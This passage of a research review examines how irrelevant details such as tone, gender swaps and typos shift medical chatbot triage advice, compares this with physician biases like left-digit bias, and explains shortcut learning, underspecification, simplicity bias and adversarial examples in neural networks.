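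DeepSeek's results suggest a different problem. Its accuracy on whether the patient should come in fell from 82.8% to around 60% under all four rewrites, including those that changed little more than pronouns. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 84%. A pronoun change and a dramatic tone seem unlikely to reduce accuracy by the same amount, so something common to all the rewrites may be responsible. Having GPT-4o reword a message without changing its gender or tone could have tested this, but the experiment didn't include that control.

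### When the physicians' advice stayed the same

Gourabathina and colleagues also ran the analysis on only those cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. This removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the rewrite and the question. The majority recommendation changed most often on the question about managing at home, in 26.5% of cases after the colorful-language rewrite and 23% after the gender swap.

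On the remaining cases, averaged over the four rewrites, the physicians gained 0.8 points and every model lost some accuracy:

| | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 points |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

GPT-4o's results varied a lot around its average. With uncertain language, its accuracy on whether the patient should come in fell from 96.0% to 86.6%, but swapping the patient's gender didn't change its accuracy on managing at home.

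The physicians' figure is weak evidence of how consistent they are. The analysis kept only cases in which a majority of physicians gave the original answer again, which almost guarantees that physicians score well. The models' losses are more useful because the cases were not selected by the models' answers. These losses show that models often changed their advice where the majority of a physician panel did not.

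The share of excluded cases is also not a flip rate for physicians, because different people read the two versions. No second panel read the unaltered cases, so we can't subtract the human equivalent of run-to-run variation. If each physician gave the usual answer 80% of the time, two panels of three would reach different majorities on about 19% of cases even with identical text. Most of the 23% excluded after a gender swap could be disagreement of this kind.

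The benchmark also bears on the claim that irrelevant details hurt women more. For most models, the difference in accuracy between women's and men's cases was too small to distinguish from zero. The exception was MedGemma, which was 8.5 points less accurate for women on whether the patient should come in. After the researchers swapped the genders, it was still 5.5 points less accurate on the cases originally about women, which now described men. If the word "female" had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it. The women's cases were probably harder for MedGemma, which is the problem noted earlier with comparing different patients who have different complaints.

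None of the five models was close to the best available when the benchmark appeared. In the X-ray experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly ignored old reports that misled weaker models. A late-2026 model might therefore lose much less than 10 points when the language is colorful, but the benchmark can't show whether it would.

### Medical students and the MedPerturb cases

An earlier comparison by the same group gives a less clear picture. Gourabathina and colleagues produced 800 texts from 200 cases for the MedPerturb dataset, released in 2025. Half of the cases were patient messages, which Llama-3-8B rewrote with changes to gender or tone. The other half were exam-style cases, which GPT-4 turned into a dialogue between an AI doctor and an AI patient, and then into a summary of the patient's answers. Four models and 36 medical students, described in the paper as clinicians, answered the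 same three triage questions.

The researchers report that gender and tone affected the models more than the students. Their measure was mutual information, which captures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × log [ P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the rewrite, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. The researchers treated a higher value as a sign of more stable decisions, but the value also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that recommends tests for 98% of patients and never changes its answer has a mutual information of about 0.10 (with natural logarithms). A student who recommends tests for half of the patients and changes the answer for one in five scores about 0.19, even though the student's decisions are far less stable.

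In MedPerturb, the models almost never recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended a test or other resource. The researchers chose mutual information because averages close to 0% or 100% can't show much movement, but mutual information also measures sensitivity poorly when answers are this lopsided. I would therefore put little weight on MedPerturb's comparison of sensitivity to tone, and more on the 2026 benchmark, which used accuracy.

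The students may have reacted strongly to colorful language. On the cancer messages, the majority of students and the majority of models agreed on whether the patient should manage at home in 38% of the original cases and 94% of the colorful ones. The models hardly ever recommended managing at home for the original messages, so most of that change probably came from the students.

The students had reason to change their answers, because the colorful and uncertain rewrites added clinical content as well as changing the tone. One original message comes from a cancer patient who feels lightheaded and nearly passed out getting out of bed. In the colorful version, she is "totally freaked out" and asks whether she should go to the emergency room. In the uncertain version, she suggests low blood pressure as a cause and wonders about drinking some water. These rewrites also made the Reddit posts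 about 45% to 60% longer.

The AI-written dialogues and summaries had the opposite pattern. Students recommended managing at home over 30% more often after reading a summary than after reading the original case, and recommended about 20% fewer tests and other resources. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. That isn't necessarily a strength, because a model that orders tests for almost everyone will look stable whatever a summary omits. The summaries sometimes left out information. One omitted the age and sex of a 45-year-old man with an itchy facial rash, along with some of the examination findings. Students may have been sensible to change their advice when they had less information.

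### More care or less

The studies seem to disagree about which way models err. In the 2025 typo experiment, Gourabathina and colleagues emphasized that altered messages led models to withhold care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse.

The disagreement comes partly from what the researchers counted. The 2025 paper doesn't list changes towards more care, but they equal all changes of answer minus changes towards less care. The figures below are percentage points above run-to-run variation, so they can be negative.

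| Rewrite and question (2025) | Towards less care | Towards more care |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful: manage at home | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Colorful: come in | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Colorful: tests and referrals | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Uncertain: manage at home | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Uncertain: come in | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Uncertain: tests and referrals | −0.6 | 2.1 |

In 2025, too, a change of tone led models to order more tests, and uncertain language moved more patients away from managing at home than towards it. The shift towards less care is clearest in the advice on whether patients should come in, where the two studies still conflict.

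In 2025 the correct answers came from clinicians' written replies to patients, and in 2026 they came from physicians who answered the three questions directly. A clinician writing a short reply on Reddit may not mention a visit that they would endorse if asked. But the correct answers only determine whether a change in a model's advice counts as a mistake, so they can't explain why the advice had already moved in one direction before anyone scored it.

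The difference in task is a more likely explanation. In 2025 the models wrote replies that Llama-3-8B then coded, while in 2026 the models answered yes or no themselves. A written reply can recommend rest and fluids while also suggesting a visit, so a small change in emphasis could change the code. MedPerturb used much the same models as the 2025 experiment but asked for a yes or no, and those models almost never chose managing at home. The form of the question may therefore strongly affect how cautious a model appears.

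How often a model recommends a visit to begin with also limits how its advice can change. A model that already tells nearly everyone to come in can hardly change except towards fewer visits, but one that starts in the middle can shift either way. The two studies used different models, which probably had different starting points. Neither paper tests this, and the obvious test would be to give the same models both tasks.

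The same change in tone can move the same model toward recommending more care in one case and less in another. Gourabathina and colleagues describe a Reddit post about stomach pain after a somewhat spicy lunch. Physicians saw no need for tests in either the original post or a version in which the patient sounded unsure. All five models agreed with them about the original but recommended tests for the unsure version. In another case, a patient undergoing treatment reported a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing. Physicians wanted the patient to come in and have tests, but four of the five models stopped recommending either when the message sounded slightly less certain.

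This makes the errors hard to correct with a simple rule. Telling a model to be more cautious when a patient hedges would help the patient who can't swallow properly, but it would also send more people with indigestion for tests. A model that recommends too much care on average can still withdraw a necessary visit because of one added word, so that tendency doesn't reliably make its mistakes safe.

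### What sways physicians

The experiments so far measure physicians on a survey platform, where their answers affect nobody, but there is also evidence from real treatment decisions. *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) compared Medicare patients admitted with a heart attack in the two weeks before their 80th birthday with those admitted in the two weeks after. Age matters for surgery, but a difference of a few weeks shouldn't, and the guidelines didn't recommend operating less at 80.

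Surgeons performed a bypass on 7.0% of the patients who were still 79 (308 of 4,426) and 5.3% of those who had turned 80 (265 of 5,036). The difference was 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7), a relative drop of about a quarter. There was no similar drop around the 77th to 79th or 81st to 83rd birthdays. This pattern suggests left-digit bias, which also makes $4.99 seem much cheaper than $5.00.

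Patients admitted after the birthday were also more likely to die within 30 days (19.8% against 17.7%, after adjustment). Missed operations can explain at most 1.7 of those 2.1 percentage points, even if surgery saved every additional patient in the younger group who received it. Either physicians also treated the older group differently in other ways, or chance made the gap look larger than it was.

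The same age threshold appears in a decision about drugs. *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* reports that 50% of 79-year-olds with early-stage pancreatic cancer received chemotherapy, compared with 45% of 80-year-olds. Survival did not differ after adjustment. The difference in treatment is weaker evidence than the birthday comparison because the groups were a full year apart in age, and chemotherapy use was already declining with age.

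Left-digit bias doesn't appear everywhere. *Left-digit bias in out-hospital cardiac arrest* examined 384,200 cardiac arrests that family members witnessed in Japan. The share of patients who received chest compressions from relatives didn't jump at ages 60, 70, 80 or 90. Relatives aren't physicians, though, and are unlikely to consider a family member's age in an emergency.

Other research concerns details with more obvious counterparts in a model's input. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied patients with heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath. Physicians were less likely to test for a blood clot in the lungs when the stated reason for the visit mentioned heart failure. All of the patients had heart failure, so mentioning it did not distinguish one patient from another. This result resembles those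 of the experiments in which one sentence in a message shifts a model's decision.

Linder and colleagues (2014), in *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics*, found that primary care clinicians prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections more often as a clinic session wore on. This effect has no direct counterpart in a model, which doesn't get tired over a morning. But a model's answer varies from run to run, so it also depends on something other than the patient.

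None of this gives a flip rate to compare with a model's. The birthday comparison measures an average shift across different patients, not how many individual decisions changed. The 1.7-point difference for surgeons and the roughly 7-point change in self-care advice caused by typos therefore don't show that surgeons are four times as consistent. The surgical result still shows that an irrelevant detail can change treatment for seriously ill patients without any AI involved.

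### One model's errors and many physicians' errors

Suppose that a model and a group of physicians each make the wrong decision for 5% of patients. Either way, about 50 of every 1,000 patients get the wrong advice. What differs is how those errors are distributed. If each physician errs independently, the total will usually stay fairly close to 50. If the errors tend to occur together, the standard deviation of the total is

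SD = √( n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) )

where n is the number of patients, p is the error rate, and ρ is the correlation between any two patients' errors. With 1,000 patients and p = 0.05, the standard deviation is about 7 when ρ is 0 and about 69 when ρ is only 0.1. The average is still 50, but 150 errors would no longer be surprising. That could happen if a software update made a model mishandle hedging messages for a few weeks. A clinic can absorb a steady trickle of unnecessary visits more easily than a sudden wave of them.

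Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two physicians each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong about a patient, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time. Someone who asks the same model again will probably get the same mistake. A different model may not help much either, since all five models changed their answer in the stomach pain example and four of the five did in the swallowing example. Gourabathina and colleagues chose those examples as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often models fail together. In MedPerturb, the four models were unanimous more often than the three students who read each case, by about 14 percentage points on average for the gender and tone rewrites. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and the models may have been right when they agreed.

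However, some physician errors are also correlated, because physicians share training, guidelines and habits of thought. The drop in surgery at 80 showed up in national data because many physicians changed their decisions in the same direction. If half had operated more after patients turned 80 and half less, the average would have stayed flat.

I think the difference between models and physicians is mostly one of degree, but it can be large. When an anxious patient hedges, one physician may take the symptoms less seriously while another asks more questions. If a model reliably mishandles hedging, every patient who writes to it that way faces the same problem, and an average error rate can hide how concentrated the errors are among those patients.

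The same uniformity makes a model's errors easier to find and correct. Olenski and colleagues needed seven years of Medicare records to detect the effect of a birthday, and no one can tell from their result which surgeons were responsible. A researcher can send a model thousands of pairs of messages in an afternoon. If a correction works, it can reach every patient at once, whereas persuading thousands of surgeons to ignore a birthday would take much longer. But a new version can also introduce a different error for everyone, so tests of the old version provide limited evidence about the new one.

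## Theory and demonstrations of how training creates the dependence

Training makes a model better at predicting the answers in its training data. A detail that is irrelevant to the task can still help it predict those answers, which is part of why models come to depend on such details. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and small networks, because researchers can control what those learn from. We can learn more from it about how the dependence can arise than about how large it is in a current chatbot.

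### Training uses any feature that predicts the answer

During training, a classifier receives an example and produces a score for each possible answer. A formula called the loss measures, as a single number, how far those scores are from the correct label. An algorithm then adjusts each of the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe what this process favors with a simple measure of usefulness. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of some feature of the input x. The usefulness of the feature is

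ρ = E[y · f(x)]

where E is the average over the data. If the feature is also either +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time, its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the simplest version of their model, putting more weight on any feature with a positive ρ lowers the loss. The formula makes no distinction between a symptom and a mark left by a scanner.

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so their training likewise rewards the use of any pattern in the earlier text that improves the prediction. This may be one source of contextual entrainment, since words in real text tend to recur.

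A small invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose a classifier must decide whether patients have a disease, and half of them do. A valid feature, such as a blood test, matches the correct answer 90% of the time. A shortcut, such as a mark on the image, matches it 95% of the time. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two are independent. The best possible classifier converts each feature into log-odds and adds them up:

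valid feature: ln(0.90 ÷ 0.10) = 2.20

shortcut: ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94

When the blood test and the mark both point to disease, the total is 5.14, or a probability of 99.4%. When the blood test points to disease and the mark points the other way, the total is negative and the probability is 32%. The classifier follows the mark whenever the two disagree, so the blood test affects its confidence but never its decision. The classifier scores 95% in training. At a hospital where the mark appears at random, it scores 50%, although the blood test alone would still score 90%.

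Real cases usually offer more than one valid clue. With three independent valid features that each match 90% of the time, the shortcut loses when all three agree (6.59 against 2.94) and decides the case when they split two to one:

| | One valid feature | Three valid features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in training | 95% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy once the shortcut is uninformative | 50% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy from the valid features alone | 90% | 97.2% |
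| Decisions that change if the shortcut is reversed | 100% | 27% |

The second classifier is unreliable only in close cases. Gibson and colleagues saw a similar pattern when models chose between patients, although other mechanisms could produce it.

Both classifiers are the best possible ones for their training data, so a better algorithm or a longer training run wouldn't help. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure and cite a real case in which a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph didn't show, so the most accurate classifier had to use the ink. But a model meant to help make the diagnosis will see the lesion before anyone has marked it.

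### Why ordinary tests miss shortcuts

Developers normally check a model on examples held back from training. If they split the data at random, the held-back examples contain the same shortcuts as the training examples, so a model that relies on those shortcuts still scores well.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the researchers changed the positions. At least three features separated the stars from the moons in the training images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. People would choose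 shape, but nothing in the images indicated that shape was the intended feature.

Such a shortcut therefore passes ordinary tests but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, most of a million new ones will too. The design of the network can help, though. A convolutional network, which processes an object the same way wherever it appears in the image, couldn't have learned the location rule.

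The paper is a perspective piece that groups known failures under one name, so it doesn't measure how common shortcuts are. One of its examples, a medical model from 2018, is still one of the clearest demonstrations.

### The pneumonia model that recognized hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. The share labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A neural network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays could therefore do well just by recognizing where an X-ray came from.

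The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. A score of 0.5 means random guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana. It also scored much lower on each training hospital separately, 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, because knowing the hospital can't help rank patients from the same hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the combined set.

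A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token wouldn't have hidden the source, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions each revealed it on its own with at least 95% certainty.

This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only its division between the hospitals varied:

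| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on, but its performance in Indiana did not improve. Performance there may have got worse, but this is less certain because the Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

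Some of the difference between hospitals came from labeling rather than illness. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. A network that recognized the hospital could therefore partly predict the image's label.

Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers.

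Newer and larger medical image models still encode which medical center an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models that learn general patterns from tissue images and that developers then adapt to particular diagnoses. All ten strongly represented the medical center, partly because centers stain their samples differently. The center was easier to predict from a model's internal representation than the type of cancer was. When classifiers built on these models got a cancer type wrong, the errors traced back to images of other cancers from the same center, which suggests that the center affected the diagnosis.

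According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the center could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten models, and only one model represented biology more strongly than the center, by a small margin. The paper also cites an analysis of 20 models in which those trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), though none was fully robust. More data seems to help, perhaps because larger collections cover more centers.

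### Simple features can beat better ones

In the invented example, the classifier followed the shortcut because the shortcut was more accurate. But networks sometimes follow a simple feature even when it is less accurate than the alternatives. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this on artificial data with an exact definition of simplicity.

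Each example was a list of numbers. A single cut-off on the simple feature separated the two classes, except in 10% of examples, where the feature was uninformative, so a network using only that feature could reach at most 95% accuracy. The classes alternated in seven bands across the values of each complex feature. A network had to learn six cut-offs to use one of these features, but could then reach 100%.

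The networks scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks weren't using the complex features. The same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple feature and trained them again. They could therefore learn the better rule from the data they had, but didn't when an easier one was available.

Shah and colleagues found the same dependence in image networks. They put a handwritten zero above every photograph of a car and a one above every photograph of a truck. Four standard networks learned to classify the images by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

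These datasets are very artificial, which later work partly addresses. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define one rigorously and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than any language model. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, the bias can make a model perform worse on one group because that group's examples are more complex for it to learn.

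I think the bias is well established, but its extreme form, in which a network makes no use of better evidence, may be much rarer outside these datasets. Shah and colleagues suggest that shortcuts in real data tend to be simple, which is plausible for a metal token on an X-ray.

### Equal scores, different behavior

When several rules fit the data about equally well, simplicity doesn't always determine which one a model learns, and the result may depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere.

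They illustrate this with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days people stay infectious. Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.2 a day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both fit perfectly, so we can't use the early data to choose between them. But the standard epidemic model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

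To find out whether real systems have this problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times and changed only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. In one test, they trained 100 versions of BERT, an early Google language model, to work out which person a pronoun referred to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But the correlation between a version's gender associations for different jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, across different types of model. A version's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much it relied on gender (a correlation of 0.08).

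Medical models had the same problem. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease performed similarly on familiar cameras but varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data. Another test used 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. When researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions to very different extents, and mostly for different patients. The altered details weren't completely irrelevant, since kidney function varies over the day and the other blood tests carry some information, but the size of their effect shouldn't depend on the random seed.

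In the structural account's invented example, a classifier that ignored the shortcut would lose 5 points of accuracy on the training data. When training is underspecified, however, an equally accurate model without the dependence may already exist, and the problem is to select it.

It also limits what we can learn from a test. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies to the one trained model tested, not to its design or training method in general. Their models are small by current standards, and training a frontier model many times to compare random seeds would be extremely expensive. The gap between Google's and Anthropic's models in the advertising study isn't evidence of this problem, because those models also differ in their data and training methods.

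### Predictive features that people don't notice

Some features predict the label in ordinary data but are too subtle for people to notice. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. For example, a tiny change to the pixels can make a classifier call a dog a cat while the picture still looks like a dog. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the altered pixels often contain real patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. Before then, many researchers had regarded these failures as flukes.

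Their main experiment tested this in three steps:

1. They took each training image and chose a new label at random, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. They altered the image very slightly until a standard classifier gave it the new label.
3. They trained a new classifier on the altered images with the new labels, which looked wrong to people, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

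The new classifier scored 63.3%, well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, which suggests that the alterations were not meaningless. Normal training gave 95.3%. In a harder version, every dog was labeled a cat, every cat was labeled as some other class, and so on, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier still scored 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust, because they predict the label on ordinary inputs but a small deliberate change to the input can reverse them. The experiment is convincing evidence that non-robust features exist and that models learn them in ordinary training. It doesn't show that they cause every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit real features of the data from "adversarial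 bugs", which exploit flaws in one particular set of weights.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did better than chance on most of the images, so people who know to look for these patterns may be able to see some of them after all. But those images may not resemble the ones Ilyas and colleagues used, in which the changes were nearly invisible.

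The 2019 account also explains why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Both have learned the same predictive patterns from similar data. This is compatible with underspecification, where models from the same training process behave differently. Most models will probably learn the strongly predictive patterns, but how much each relies on weaker patterns, or on those that duplicate other evidence, may depend on chance. If so, asking a second model would protect a patient against only some irrelevant details.

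### A theory that predicts stability

Other research suggests that a language model's output should be hard to change. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built around the attention heads described earlier. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that this design makes it hard to learn rules whose output depends on many parts of the input at once.

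They study inputs made of n bits, each with two possible values. The sensitivity s(x, f) is the number of bits in input x that would change the output of rule f if someone changed that bit alone. The average sensitivity is the mean over all possible inputs:

as(f) = (1 ÷ 2ⁿ) × Σₓ s(x, f)

Three simple rules show the range. PARITY asks whether the number of ones is even, so changing any bit changes the answer. MAJORITY asks whether there are more ones than zeros. FIRST reports the first bit and ignores the rest. I worked out the figures below for inputs of 101 bits:

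| Rule | Average sensitivity | Random one-bit changes that alter the answer | Highest sensitivity of any input |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 101 | 100% | 101 |
| MAJORITY | about 8 | about 8% | 51 |
| FIRST | 1 | about 1% | 1 |

Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive rule on long inputs, tiny random changes to its weights usually make it compute a different, much less sensitive rule. Training adjusts weights in small steps, so weights that compute a highly sensitive rule are hard to reach. In line with this, experiments show that transformers consistently struggle with PARITY on long inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers learned less sensitive rules than LSTMs, an older kind of network, when both fitted the same random labels. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision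 Adulteration* (2025) cites further work in which lower sensitivity was associated with better robustness.

The theory concerns average sensitivity, and a model with a low average can still be highly sensitive on particular inputs, so typos and stray sentences can change its decisions. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) clarifies this by looking at how sensitivity is distributed across inputs. Under MAJORITY, most inputs have a sensitivity of zero, because no single change can alter the answer. All of the sensitivity is in the nearly balanced inputs. With 101 bits, about 16% of inputs are split 51 to 50, and changing any one of the 51 bits in the majority would change the answer. Similarly, when a patient's case is close for the model, there may be many small details that could each change the decision.

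A different failure is possible with FIRST, which has very low average sensitivity even though its output depends entirely on one bit. A model can ignore 99% of possible changes and still depend completely on one irrelevant detail. The classifier that always followed the mark on the image used a rule of this kind. Kövér and colleagues prove that transformers can't learn FIRST for sufficiently long inputs, but in practice transformers learn it well at the lengths researchers have tried.

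The preference for low sensitivity can cause errors. According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), when random noise corrupts the training inputs, the rule that best fits the noisy data is often less sensitive than the true rule. A transformer may then learn that rule and never learn the true one.

These proofs are about strings of bits, with every string equally likely, and real messages are nothing like that. Hahn and Rofin also note that the constraint disappears when a transformer can write down intermediate steps, as many current models do. The theory leads me to expect that most small changes to a message will do nothing, which fits the modest flip rates in the experiments above, but we can't tell from it which changes will matter.

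### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Text contains shortcuts that images don't, such as grammatical structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models link a sentence's grammatical structure to its subject area. If geography questions usually follow one pattern of adverbs, verbs and nouns, a model might use that pattern as a clue to the answer. In their main illustration, a model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same grammatical pattern.

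To control what the models learned, they further trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sentence structure. The researchers then tested the models with altered sentences. Some kept the structure but replaced key words with antonyms or random words. Others kept the meaning but changed the structure, or expressed a fact in the structure that belonged to another subject. The table shows the share of correct answers for three sizes of model, measured in billions of parameters:

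| Test sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in training | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Same structure, antonyms | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Same structure, random words | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Same meaning, new structure | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Structure from another subject | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The antonyms hardly affected the models' answers, so the models relied little on what the sentence said about Paris. But they usually failed when random words filled the same structure, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" isn't a typical example. The models seem to have needed a reasonably normal sentence with the right structure and the name of the place or person.

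The best evidence that the models link structure to subject is in the last two rows. The largest model scored 0.84 on paraphrases but 0.40 when the structure came from another subject. If the models only had trouble with unfamiliar sentences, the two scores should have been about equal, and for the smallest model they nearly were. The largest model's gap suggests that the borrowed structure misled it.

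The design encouraged this, however. The researchers deliberately used vague wording, such as saying that two things share "an established relationship", so that words like "located" wouldn't reveal the subject. Structure was then one of the few clues to the kind of answer needed, so it was reasonable for the model to use it. The experiment shows that a model can learn the link when the training data make it useful, but ordinary text usually contains better clues.

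Shaib and colleagues also looked for the link in existing models. When judging the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o had an accuracy with synonyms of 0.69 on structures they classed as familiar and 0.36 on the others. They call their GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether OpenAI trained it on the relevant dataset. I also see a problem with how they classed the structures, which was as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording and unfamiliar if it answered incorrectly. A model that does worse on some phrasings for any reason would then score lower on the "unfamiliar" group. Sorting the structures by how often they appear in the training data would avoid this, but it requires access to that data. The tests also didn't include models that reason in writing before answering, so they don't show whether working through a question step by step weakens the link.

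## Experiments on the inside of the model

With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can read the logit of every possible next token, measure how strongly each attention head attends to each earlier word, and switch heads off to see what changes. Several teams have used these methods to trace how an irrelevant word at the start of the input affects the answer. Most of them study contextual entrainment, the tendency that made "Promotion" a more likely answer to the question about mangoes.

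### How hard a stray word pulls

To measure the effect, Niu and colleagues used questions with very short answers, such as the capital of a country or the color of a fruit. They recorded the model's logits for each question alone, then again with text added before it. The added text was a true statement of the same kind about something else, a true statement on another topic, or one random word. The table gives average probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The "stray word" is the word in the added text that competes with the correct answer.

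| Text before the question | Correct answer, without → with the text | Stray word, without → with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Related true statement | 39% → 47% | 0.5% → 3% |
| Unrelated true statement | 38% → 35% | 0.008% → 0.25% |
| One random word | 38% → 34% | 0.03% → 0.35% |

The random word became about 10 times as likely, and in the other four models tested it became about 13 to 100 times as likely. The starting probabilities were tiny, though, and a word with a probability of 0.35% will rarely be the answer. The correct answer lost about 4 percentage points, and the random word gained only 0.3 of them. Most of the lost probability therefore went to words that were not in the input, which copying doesn't explain.

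The related statements made the stray word more likely, but on average they also made the correct answer more likely, as the sentence about Russia did in the example about Argentina.

False statements in the prompt influenced the model's answer more than true ones. When the question was which continent Greece is on, "Japan is in Africa" increased the likelihood of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" increased the likelihood of "Asia". Even if the false claim about Japan were true, it wouldn't change the answer about Greece. Niu and colleagues see this as a warning about misinformation, but they don't establish why it happens.

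### Finding the heads responsible

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. Testing them one at a time could miss heads that work together, and there are far too many combinations to test every one. Niu and colleagues instead gave each head a switch and used an algorithm to learn which heads to turn off. The algorithm adjusts the switches in small steps, as ordinary training adjusts weights, while the model's weights stay fixed.

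Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, use a version of the same search that amounts to minimizing

loss = −(average margin with the chosen heads off) + λ × (average probability that a head is off)

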